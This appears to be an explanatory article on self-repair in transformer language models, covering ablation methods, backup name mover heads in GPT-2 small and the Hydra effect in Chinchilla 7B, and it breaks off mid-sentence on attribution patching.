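# Self-repair in language models and the difficulty of predicting what an ablation will do

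## Removing a part of a language model and measuring what changes

Self-repair occurs when researchers disable one part of a large language model and later parts change their output, making up some of the loss. Wang, Variengien and colleagues first described it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They found that in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, spare parts began to copy a name once the usual ones were disabled.

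Self-repair matters most to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies a model's internals to work out how it produces its output. A basic experiment in this field is to remove a part, run the model again, and judge the part's importance by how much worse the model performs. If other parts compensate, the drop in performance is smaller than the part's contribution, sometimes much smaller.

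### The parts and their sum

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position in the text, it gives every token that might come next a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a token whose logit is 0.7 above another's is about twice as probable. Many experiments therefore report a logit difference, which is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a specified competitor. Wang and colleagues used sentences in which two people, say Mary and John, go to a store and John then gives a drink to someone the model has to name. The right answer is "Mary", so the logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

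Nearly all current language models are transformers, and most work on self-repair relies on the description of them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first turns each token into a long list of numbers, called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of a running total at the token's position, called the residual stream. The model then applies a stack of layers, which contain two kinds of parts. Attention heads move information between positions, so a head working at the end of a prompt can fetch a name from near the start. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time and consist of thousands of small units called neurons. Every head and every MLP layer takes the current total as its input, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. Nothing in the stream is overwritten, so a later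 part can cancel what an earlier one wrote only by adding the negative of it.

The final state of the residual stream, r, is therefore a plain sum:

r = embedding + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Each c is the output of one component, a word that covers heads, MLP layers and single neurons alike. To get the logits the model rescales r and multiplies it by a fixed matrix W, the unembedding:

logits = W · Norm(r)

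The rescaling is either LayerNorm or RMSNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the entries of r and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, while most open-weight language models released after 2023 use RMSNorm, according to *Bug or Feature²* (2026). In both, the divisor depends on all of r, so removing one term changes the divisor for all the others. But if we hold the divisor at its normal value, each logit, like r, is a sum with one term per component, plus at most a constant.

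### Ablation, direct effect and total effect

To ablate a component is to replace its output while the model runs, so that its normal contribution is lost. There are three common replacements:

- Zero ablation puts in zeros.
- Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over a reference set of prompts.
- Resample ablation puts in the output that the same component gave on another prompt.

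Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, an arbitrary value for the rest of the model. Later components may depend on the average output as if it were a constant, as Wang and colleagues pointed out after zero ablation gave them noisy results. Mean ablation keeps that average and removes only what varies across the reference set. The choice between the two methods can considerably change a component's measured importance.

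McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, took two measures of importance from the theory of causal inference. The direct effect is what a component's output adds to the logits with every other component held fixed. Because the components' outputs are summed, one can calculate it without ablating anything, by multiplying the component's output by the row of W for the token in question, with the divisor frozen. The total effect is the change in the model's output after an ablation when all later components are free to respond. *Successor Heads* (2023) distinguishes the two by where a head's output is swapped for its replacement. Making the swap in the final sum, after every layer has run, gives the direct effect, while making it at the head's own place in the stack gives the total effect, since everything downstream then works from the altered stream.

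A component's total and direct effects can differ for unsurprising reasons. A component at an earlier token position has no direct effect on the next-token prediction, because its output reaches the last position only through attention heads, but it may still be vital. In most layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, however, McGrath and colleagues measured a total effect smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since an ablation removes the component's own contribution to the answer and also leaves later components working from bad input, which should make the prediction worse.

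The expectation assumes that later components all act on the ablated component's output in the same direction. If some of them act in the opposite direction, or do more when that output is missing, the total effect of the ablation can shrink to almost nothing.

### Self-repair as a number

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the gap between the two effects directly:

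self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

Both changes run from the normal model to the ablated one, and the second refers only to the component that was ablated. Take their example of an attention head with a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token. Ablating it changes its direct effect by about −0.5. If nothing else in the model reacted, the logit would fall by 0.5 as well. Suppose it falls by only 0.2. Then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and more than half of the loss has come back from somewhere. (The "about" is there because Rushing and Nanda used resample ablation. The output borrowed from another prompt usually has a direct effect near zero on the token at hand, but not exactly zero.)

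The number can also be negative. If the logit had fallen by 0.8, the result would be −0.3, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. This outcome matches the simple expectation. Repair can also exceed the original loss, in which case the model gives the correct token a higher score without the head than with it.

All of this is bookkeeping. The formula gives the size of the gap and leaves open what fills it.

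### Takeover and anti-erasure

There are two basic ways for later components to offset an ablation, and McGrath and colleagues separated them with a toy equation:

y = x + f(x, u)

Let u be the input and x an early component that copies it, so x = u. A later component, f, receives both u and x, and y is the output. If the ablation sets x to zero, which functions f would leave y unchanged?

One answer is erasure, where f = −x. The later component always writes the negative of the earlier component's output, so y is zero whether or not x is there. The other answer is takeover, where f equals 0 when x = u and equals u otherwise. The later component adds nothing while the earlier one works and supplies the missing value when it does not. The two cases run as follows with u = 2.

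| Later component | Run | x | f(x, u) | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | normal | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Erasure | x set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takeover | normal | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Takeover | x set to 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In both cases the direct effect of x is 2, the total effect is zero and self-repair comes to 2. The formula cannot tell them apart. What does tell them apart is the normal run, where the erasing component is already busy and the backup is not. (McGrath and colleagues kept the word "self-repair" for the second case. Rushing and Nanda apply it to both, and that broader use is the more convenient one.)

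In practice, erasure is rarely complete. Rushing and Nanda imagine an early component that adds x to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x, so that the pair adds 0.3x. Zero-ablating the early component may leave the later one with nothing to subtract. The logit then falls by only 0.3x, although the early component's direct effect was x, so self-repair is 0.7x. They call this anti-erasure, because the repair comes from the later component no longer subtracting. The term applies only if the later component is responding to the early one. If a third component drives both, ablating the early one leaves the subtraction in place and there is no self-repair.

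A small total effect means different things in the two cases. Under anti-erasure, 0.3x is a fair measure of how much the early component contributed to the answer, given the erasure that always followed, and the direct effect overstates that contribution. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) criticizes the use of direct effects to measure importance for this reason, since the method assumes that what a component writes stays in the residual stream until the end. Under takeover, the direct effect better describes the component's contribution in the intact model, and the ablation understates it. Neither measure is correct in general, so a researcher who has only the two numbers cannot tell which to believe.

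Real models mix takeover and anti-erasure. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) splits the repair in GPT-2 XL, a larger GPT-2 model, into its sources. The study zero-ablated the ten attention heads that did most to raise the correct name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. The rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Anti-erasure accounted for 0.32, as heads that normally push the correct name down pushed it down less. Another 0.51 was the net change in all the remaining heads and MLP layers. That looks like takeover, though this total can hide some further anti-erasure among the MLP layers. The remaining 0.14 or so came from a change in the final normalization's divisor, which can happen without any other component responding to the ablation.

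### Behavior that comes from the prompt

The components that researchers most want to measure by removing them include those behind in-context learning, which is an improvement or change in a model's behavior caused by material in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, noted that in-context learning makes a model's behavior after a long prompt harder to anticipate. They also distinguished two ways of measuring it. One is to give the model a few worked examples of a task and count how often it gets the next case right. The other is to check how much better it predicts tokens late in a text than tokens early on.

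Explanations often involve two kinds of attention head, induction heads and function vector heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the score of "sat". It relies on a head in an earlier layer that marks each token with the one before it. A function vector head carries more abstract information about the task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found a small set of heads whose outputs, averaged over many prompts for the same task and then summed, form a compact representation of that task, called a function vector. Adding the function vector for "give the opposite" to the residual stream often makes a model produce antonyms with no examples in the prompt.

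Both are good descriptions of what a part does, but predicting an ablation's effect also requires estimating how much of the behavior would disappear if the part were removed. Can we predict the size of that effect from a description of the parts?

Interpretability researchers usually describe a behavior by its circuit, the small set of components they hold responsible for it, but there are reasons to doubt that these components are specific to that behavior. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. When the circuits were made of whole heads and MLP blocks, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy only slightly more than ablating another task's circuit. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. Circuits made of single neurons were far more specific, with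 differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but few of the same neurons appeared from one example of a task to the next.

Model size also makes the effect of an ablation harder to predict. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order, after removing heads whose direct effects totaled 0.5 logits in each model. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, became about 0.05 logits better at telling the two names apart, while the largest, with 12 billion, became about 0.38 logits worse. A forecast based only on what the heads did and how much they contributed would have been the same for both.

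Researchers disagree about whether a better description of self-repair would make the effects of ablation easier to predict. Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair varied so much from token to token that they thought it unlikely to follow simple rules. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does follow a simple rule, with a later component responding in fixed proportion to the signal removed. They also argue that the component already responded this way before the ablation, and that the weights alone can be used to roughly predict which responses will be strong.

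## Backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while trying to explain, head by head, how GPT-2 small finishes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". To check that they had found every head that supplies the name, they ablated the three they knew about, and the model still answered almost as well as before.

### The task and its circuit

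The task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink, and John is the subject, whose name appears twice. The test sentences came from 15 templates filled with random first names, places and objects, with the two names in either order. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a logit 3.56 higher than the wrong one on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of sentences. Its average probability was 49%, because the sentences can also continue with a word other than a name.

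One way to solve the task is to list the names so far, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 small does much the same, using 26 of its 144 attention heads, which they sort into seven classes. In the labels below, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Mark each token with the one before it |
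| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Link the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the copied name |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Copy the name once the name movers are gone |

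Wang and colleagues used their description of the circuit to correctly predict the direction, though not the size, of one change in the model's behavior. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the right name as well should cause more errors. They inserted a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The average logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated the subject's name instead.

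### Path patching

They worked backward from the output, starting with the heads that write the name into the final prediction. To find these heads they introduced path patching, which measures a head's influence along chosen routes through the model. It goes as follows:

1. Run the model on a normal sentence and on a copy in which three unrelated names replace the originals, so that no name repeats. Store every head's output from both runs.
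2. Run the normal sentence again, but give one head its output from the three-name copy. Hold all the other heads at their stored normal outputs, and let the MLP layers and the normalization recompute.
3. Record what now arrives at a chosen receiver, such as the final residual stream or the input of a later head.
4. Run the normal sentence once more, changing only what the receiver gets, and see how far the logit difference moves.

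Path patching with the final residual stream as the receiver measures a head's direct effect. This is a slightly looser measure than the calculation from the sum of outputs, because later MLP layers can still change their outputs in response. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 increased it.

Wang and colleagues classified the first three heads as name movers after further checks. On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object, and the more a head attended to a name, the more it raised that name's logit (correlation above 0.81). They also copy names in general. When Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

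Repeating the procedure with earlier receivers revealed the rest of the circuit. An attention head uses a query vector to determine where it attends, and path patching into the name movers' queries identified the four S-inhibition heads. Patching into those heads then identified the duplicate token and induction heads. *MURANO* (2026), which presents a software package for experiments of this kind, reports the same three name movers and the same two negative ones as the strongest heads. It found less consistent support for the link to the S-inhibition heads, since disrupting that link lowered the logit difference for 9.9 and 10.0 but raised it for 9.6.

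Wang and colleagues ablated a head, as opposed to patching one path out of it, by replacing its output with its average over the three-name sentences. They averaged within each template, so the replacement kept any grammatical information the head normally outputs. An average over ordinary IOI sentences would remove the information about which name was repeated but keep the information that some name was, which helps with the task. When the team averaged over ordinary IOI sentences in an early version of the work, ablating the duplicate token and induction heads seemed to have little effect.

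### Ablating the name movers

Ablating all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, or about 0.2 logits. Wang and colleagues then ran path patching again on the ablated model. Heads that had made small positive contributions before were now the main contributors. The negative name movers also suppressed the correct name less, and head 10.7 raised it slightly, so part of the recovery came from this reduced suppression (anti-erasure) rather than from backup heads.

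The group of eight backup heads is loosely defined. Some S-inhibition heads also helped the model predict the right name after the ablation. Wang and colleagues kept only the heads that belonged to no other class and had an effect above a 2% threshold. They call this choice arbitrary but add that the exact selection makes little difference to how the circuit behaves.

They also looked at what the eight heads do in the intact model, and found four kinds of behavior:

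- Four heads (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) closely resemble name movers.
- Two heads (10.2 and 11.9) attend equally to both names and copy both.
- One head (11.2) attends more to the first "John" and writes mostly that name.
- One head (9.7) attends to the second "John". The main text describes it as copying the name, while the appendix describes it as writing negatively.

Few of the backup heads are inactive before any ablation. Some are active but hard to detect by logit difference, because a head that raises the logits for "Mary" and "John" by the same amount adds nothing to the difference between them.

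### Why a faithful circuit can mispredict an ablation

A circuit that included everything except the backups might reproduce the model's normal behavior very well but behave differently from the model when someone ablates the name movers. To catch problems like this, Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit. In these criteria, F(M) is the average logit difference of the whole model M, F(C) is that of a circuit C with every head outside it ablated, and the backslash means "without".

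- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small, so the circuit alone does about as well as the whole model.
- Completeness: for every set K of heads in the circuit, |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small. The circuit and the model should still agree after the same ablation.
- Minimality: for every head v in the circuit, there is some set K such that removing v makes a clear difference once K is gone. The score is |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|.

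Their illustration is a model with two identical paths, C₁ and C₂, joined by a logical OR, so either path is enough. Suppose the logit difference is 3 when at least one path works and 0 when neither does.

| Ablation | Whole model | Circuit with C₁ only | Circuit with both paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C₁ | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| C₁ and C₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who has found only C₁ has a perfectly faithful circuit, but ablating it leaves the model's score at 3 because C₂ is still running. The researcher would naturally expect the ablation to destroy the behavior, and the intact model's performance would not reveal this mistake. The completeness test detects the mistake with K = C₁. The example also explains why minimality allows a prior ablation. While C₂ is running, removing part of C₁ changes nothing, so that part looks useless unless C₂ is ablated first.

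The name movers and backup heads in GPT-2 small only approximate a strict OR, in which ablating either group alone would cause no loss. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, ablated these groups on one sentence template. The loss was 0.463 logits from ablating the three name movers, 0.350 from ablating the eight backups, and 1.869 from ablating all eleven heads, more than twice the sum of the separate losses. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found a similar excess.

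*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that automated searches for circuits have the same difficulty. Most of these searches start from a normal run and corrupt one connection at a time. If either of two connections is enough to produce the output (an OR relation), corrupting the first changes nothing and the search discards it. The second is then essential, so the search keeps it. The resulting circuit therefore depends on the order of the search, and methods that estimate all the effects at once from gradients can miss both connections. Chen and colleagues propose also searching in the opposite direction, starting from a corrupted run and restoring connections, because restoring either one recovers the output. When they applied this to IOI in GPT-2 small, the OR connections they found came almost entirely from heads with the same function.

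### How the circuit scored

In a test of faithfulness, the 26-head circuit came within 0.46 of the whole model's score of 3.56, reaching 87% of full performance. This percentage depends on the setup, as a reimplementation in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) scored 3.24 against the whole model's 4.11, or 79%.

Wang and colleagues also tested a naive circuit of 13 heads, with no backups and no negative name movers. Its gap from the whole model was only 0.1, so by faithfulness alone it was the better of the two circuits. But when they ablated random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, the full model did much better than expected from the naive circuit, as in the OR example.

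The 26-head circuit passed those two tests. Checking every possible set K would have taken far too long, so a greedy search was also used to look for bad cases. At each step, the search drew ten heads at random from those remaining in the circuit and added to K the one that gave the highest incompleteness score. The worst set it found scored 3.09, which means that a prediction of the ablation's effect based on the circuit was off by 87% of the original logit difference (the match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence). The naive circuit did about as badly under the same search.

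Random sets of ablated heads gave small errors, but a search for the worst sets found large ones. The sets it found mixed heads from several classes. One contained two name movers (9.9 and 9.6), two induction heads (5.8 and 5.5) and a previous token head (2.2). Wang and colleagues could not interpret these sets, so nobody could have used the circuit diagram to predict which ablations it would be wrong about.

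The minimality results give the clearest view of the backups at work. Every head passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. For the name movers and six of the backups, the scores come from removing heads from the circuit one after another:

| Head removed, in order | Logit difference afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 2.62 |
| 9.9 | 2.26 |
| 10.0 | 1.91 |
| 9.6 | 2.11 |
| 10.10 | 1.88 |
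| 10.6 | 1.65 |
| 10.2 | 1.49 |
| 10.1 | 1.37 |
| 11.2 | 0.95 |
| 9.7 | 0.81 |

The starting value does not match the 3.10 implied by the faithfulness score, so the pattern is more informative than the level. Removing the three name movers lowers the value by 0.51 in total, and removing the six backups lowers it by another 1.30. Removing 9.6 after the other two name movers helps the right answer. The largest single drop, 0.42, comes when 11.2 is removed after the heads before it in the sequence. Because 11.2 writes mostly "John" in the intact model, a forecast based on its normal behavior would have been that removing it helps the right answer.

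### Dropout and the word "backup"

Wang and colleagues hypothesized that models develop spare heads because of dropout, a training method that sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each step. A model trained this way has to work with some activations missing, so training might favor heads that can stand in for one another. They did not test this hypothesis.

Dropout cannot be the whole explanation for backup heads, because McGrath and colleagues found compensation in models trained without it, but it could strengthen the effect. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that further training on IOI sentences increased the self-repair of head 9.9, and tentatively attributes this to dropout and a growing number of backup heads. If backups depended entirely on dropout, they would be peculiar to older models. Developers of large language models no longer use dropout,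 according to *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025), because a model that sees its training data only once hardly overfits.

Another possibility is that the backup heads are not really spares. Wang and colleagues thought training was unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, and noted that parts are more likely to look redundant when studied on only a narrow slice of the training data. Rushing and Nanda later ran GPT-2 small on more general text and found that the backup heads moved names there too, even with nothing ablated. The backup heads also began to copy names when Rushing and Nanda fed them the residual stream that the name movers normally read.

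Rushing and Nanda suggest that name mover heads and their backups respond to the same signal, roughly that a name needs copying. The first head to pick up the signal copies the name and probably leaves a mark that this has been done. Ablating that head leaves the signal in place for a later head. They present this as speculation and count the S-inhibition heads as evidence against a general version of it, since those heads belong to a chain of specialized steps.

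The label "backup" fits some of the eight heads better than others. Ablating the name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) cannot change the output of heads 9.0 and 9.7, because none of the name movers is in an earlier layer. Head 9.0 behaves like a name mover in the intact model, so it is better described as a weak name mover than as a backup. The heads in layers 10 and 11 can respond to a loss in layer 9, but if they also copy names in ordinary text, "backup" describes their role in the IOI sentences, not a fixed function.

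## The Hydra effect in Chinchilla 7B

Wang and colleagues left open whether compensation like that of the backup heads happens outside their one task. In July 2023 McGrath and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, showed that it does. They ablated whole layers of a much larger model as it completed factual statements, and found cases where one attention layer lost its output and a later one contributed more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads in place of any it lost. (The comparison is loose, as they point out, because the model still ends up worse off on average.)

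### The model and the prompts

The model is a 7-billion-parameter member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Each of its 32 layers has an attention layer followed by an MLP layer, so there are 64 parts to ablate. DeepMind trained it without any form of dropout, including those that switch off whole layers at random.

The prompts are short factual statements with the end missing. McGrath and colleagues describe them as coming from Counterfact, a dataset that *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced to test methods for editing the facts a model has stored. Each record has a subject (Honus Wagner), a relation ("professionally plays the sport of"), the true object (baseball) and a plausible false one. The Chinchilla experiments used only the subject and the relation, leaving the model to supply "baseball".

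McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 prompts. Counterfact is much larger, with 21,919 records according to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024). The prompts may have come from Known-Facts, a smaller file released alongside the same work on editing, in which Ahmad and colleagues count exactly 1,209 records. Either way, the prompts cover only one kind of text. McGrath and colleagues listed the rest of the training distribution and the effect of prompt length among the things still to test.

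### Two measures of a layer's importance

Both measures follow the token that the intact model ranks highest as the next word. They use centered logits, which are logits minus the average over the whole vocabulary, so a layer that raises every token equally does not count as important. Unlike the logit difference in the IOI experiments, these measures do not compare the token with a specific alternative, so a layer that raised "baseball" and "football" equally would still count as important.

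The two measures of a layer are:

- unembedding measure = the token's logit calculated from the layer's output alone
- ablation measure = the token's logit after ablating the layer − its logit in the normal run

The unembedding measure is the layer's direct effect, calculated from the normal run with the logit lens. If the layer's normal output a adds u(a) to the logit and a replacement a′ adds u(a′), then replacing a with a′ while holding every other layer fixed changes the logit by u(a′) − u(a). Since u(a′) is usually close to zero, the change is about −u(a), the negative of the unembedding measure.

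The ablation measure is the total effect. It is negative when the ablation hurts performance, so comparing the two measures means comparing their magnitudes.

To ablate a layer, McGrath and colleagues replaced its output at the last position with its output on 15 other prompts, one at a time, and averaged the 15 effects. They preferred this to mean ablation because each replacement is a real output of the layer, which an average may not be. The drawback is that individual replacements gave quite different results, and only averaging their effects brought the ablated layer's direct effect reliably close to zero.

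The two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers, and the direct effect was larger for most prompts and layers. Late layers have few layers after them that could respond to an ablation, so the measures can differ less there.

### Ablating attention layer 18

To find out where the response came from, McGrath and colleagues calculated every layer's direct effect in the normal run and again after the ablation. Layers before the ablated one cannot change, so any difference has to come from later ones.

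In their main example, they ablated attention layer 18, which had been raising the top token strongly. Attention layer 20 then raised it substantially more than before, while the other attention layers barely changed. Many of the late MLP layers had been lowering the top token in the normal run, and after the ablation they lowered it less. In terms of the toy equation, the one ablation produced both takeover and anti-erasure.

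Work on GPT-2 XL by Meng and colleagues suggests how layer 20 could supply an answer that layer 18 had been supplying. When they corrupted the subject's name with noise, the probability of the right answer fell by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single internal state, in layer 15 at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. They proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall the fact at the subject's position, and that attention in later layers then copies it to the end of the prompt. If Chinchilla 7B works the same way, ablating layer 18 at the last position leaves the fact intact at "Wagner", and layer 20 can still copy it from there. This would fit the example, but the Chinchilla experiments did not test it.

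McGrath and colleagues also did not test whether layer 20 replaces everything that layer 18 provided. A layer can raise a token's logit directly, but it can also write features that later layers use. The other attention layers may have been steady because they did not depend on layer 18's features, or because layer 20 restored those features too. They thought that separating these possibilities would require ablating several layers together.

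An attention layer also contains many heads, which "The Hydra Effect" did not study individually. The extra contribution from layer 20 could come from one head or several, and from different heads on different prompts.

### The compensatory effect

McGrath and colleagues called these examples largely anecdotal, and went on to ablate every layer on every prompt. To summarize the response they defined the compensatory effect, which is the sum of the changes in direct effect across all the later layers. For an ablation of attention layer m it is:

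CE = Σ ΔDE(attention layers m+1 to 32) + Σ ΔDE(MLP layers m to 32)

ΔDE is a layer's direct effect after the ablation minus its direct effect before. The second sum starts at m because the MLP layer in the same block runs after the attention layer. The total is nearly the same as Rushing and Nanda's self-repair measure, which also counts any change in the final normalization.

The numbers below are invented, but they show how the sum works:

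| Part of the model | Direct effect, normal run | Direct effect, layer 18 ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layer 18 | 2.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Attention layer 20 | 0.5 | 1.3 | +0.8 |
| Late MLP layers | −1.5 | −0.9 | +0.6 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.6 |

The compensatory effect is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 logits. The ablation removed 2.0 logits and compensation restored 70% of that, so the total effect is a loss of 0.6.

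For each attention layer, they then fitted a straight line across the prompts, relating the layer's direct effect to the compensatory effect of ablating it. The slope shows how much is recovered per logit lost. The share of variance explained shows how consistently the compensation follows the loss from prompt to prompt.

The fit was poor in the early layers, where ablation did a lot of damage even though the layers had almost no direct effect. It was also poor in the last few layers, which have few layers after them to compensate. In between, the fit was very good, and it peaked at layer 23, where the line explained 92% of the variance. The slope was below one at every layer after 13, so compensation was incomplete on average. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logits.

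If a layer's slope is 0.7 and the fit is tight, the total effect of ablating it should be about 30% of its direct effect, and one could predict this from a normal run. But the slope had to be estimated from ablations, and it describes whole layers on one type of prompt. Rushing and Nanda later rejected the idea that self-repair is a constant 70% for single heads on general text.

The source of the compensation also changes with depth. When the ablated layer is early, changes in later attention layers contribute more than changes in MLP layers. By layer 22 the MLP response predicts the compensation better, and at layer 23 almost all of the compensation comes from MLP layers erasing less. The 92% figure therefore mostly measures how consistently the MLP layers erase less. It is weak evidence for the Hydra effect in the narrow sense of one attention layer taking over from another, although McGrath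 and colleagues present it as evidence of that effect.

A small total effect is therefore a reasonable estimate of what attention layer 23 contributes, but it would understate the role of layer 18, because another attention layer compensates when layer 18 is ablated.

Ahmad and colleagues object more generally to locating compensation this way. The unembedding matrix maps the final residual stream to logits, and it becomes a less reliable guide to a component's output the further that component is from the end. They think this is why studies based on direct effects have found compensating components only in late layers. The objection weakens the claims about which layer is responsible, but not the total, since every change in a logit has to arrive through some layer's direct effect. If an early MLP layer responded to the ablation and a later layer passed the change on, the compensation would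 be attributed to the later layer.

### Erasure without an ablation

The MLP layers in Chinchilla 7B worked against the top token even without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in other models running normally. It treats each attention layer and its MLP layer as one layer, and compares the directions of different layers' outputs over about 100,000 tokens. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, neighboring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

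MLP layers seem to do most of this. Their outputs tended to oppose both the attention output just before them and the previous MLP layer's output, whereas attention layers tended to agree with one another.

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether each layer was responding to the one before by scaling a layer's output to between zero and twice its normal size. The next layer's opposition grew almost linearly with the size of that output. When they removed the output altogether, the next layer could switch from opposing it to replacing it, by writing in the same direction as the missing output. This effect was strongest in the earlier layers. The researchers caution that removing an output entirely puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that the reversal may have a different cause from the usual opposition.

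For the neighboring layers that showed this opposition, *The Hydra Effect* approximates the second layer's response as a linear function of small changes in its input. The second layer cancelled some of the strongest directions in the first layer's output almost exactly and reinforced others by about half. The paper suggests that a layer adds several candidate features and the next layer removes those that do not fit the context. At the "202" in "1,808,202", for instance, one layer might add features for hundreds, thousands and millions as the scale of the number, and the next would remove the wrong ones. The paper does not test this explanation directly.

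This may not be the same erasure as in Chinchilla 7B. The opposition between neighbors is strongest in the first two-thirds of a model, while the MLP layers that lower the top token come late. Two outputs can also point in opposite directions overall without having opposite effects on a particular token. But both results make it less surprising that an ablation changes what later layers write, since so much of their normal output depends on what came just before.

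### Dropout and "natural dropout"

Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout and still compensates for ablations, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair. McGrath and colleagues say that they disprove the dropout hypothesis of Wang and colleagues, and they are right if the hypothesis is a general claim about where self-repair comes from. They could not test whether dropout strengthens the effect, because they had no version of the model trained with dropout for comparison.

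Dropout might even discourage one form of erasure, in which neighboring layers oppose each other. The two families in which Patrawala and colleagues did not find this opposition were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi, and they tentatively connect its absence to dropout in both designs. This evidence is weak because two families can share much besides dropout.

With dropout ruled out as the general cause, it is unclear why a model would develop self-repair. A model in normal use never loses an attention layer, so the ability to compensate for losing one seems to waste parameters. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the ability helps during training. Weight updates may occasionally break a component, acting as a kind of "natural dropout", and training would then favor models whose other layers can compensate. They stress that this is a conjecture, and they mention superposition, in which a model stores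 more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, as another suggested cause.

The puzzle is about takeover, though. Anti-erasure needs no special provision for damage, because the MLP layers erase in every normal run. The MLP response accounts for nearly all the compensation at layer 23, so much of what the Chinchilla experiments measured can be explained without natural dropout. Patrawala and colleagues examined training checkpoints of OLMo 7B, an openly released model, but these do not settle the matter either. The opposition between neighboring layers was missing 5% of the way through training, had begun to appear by 21%, and kept strengthening afterward. The model therefore learned it, but could have done so because it helped with ordinary prediction.

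### A warning for automated circuit search

McGrath and colleagues came across the Hydra effect while trying to automate ablation studies. A program that ranks components by total effect will rank a component too low if later layers compensate for most of the effect of removing it. They add that important components may be the most likely to withstand ablation, in which case the program would most underrate the components that researchers most want to find.

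They took some comfort from compensation being incomplete, since a search can still detect the remaining 30% or so of a component's effect. Rushing and Nanda add that a circuit search only has to decide whether a component belongs in the circuit. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they will often still rank at the top even when their effects are greatly underestimated. This helps a search find the main components, but it helps much less with their backups. Gong and colleagues found that the known backup heads in GPT-2 small rank near the bottom when heads are ablated one at a time.

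Faster searches have an additional problem. Ablating every component separately is impractical in a large model. In a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, a prompt of 1,024 tokens involves about 2.7 billion neuron activations, each needing its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied a shortcut called attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once. (Kramár also worked on the Hydra study.) For each component it multiplies the change in output that an ablation would make by the gradient, the rate at which the result responds to a small change in that output:

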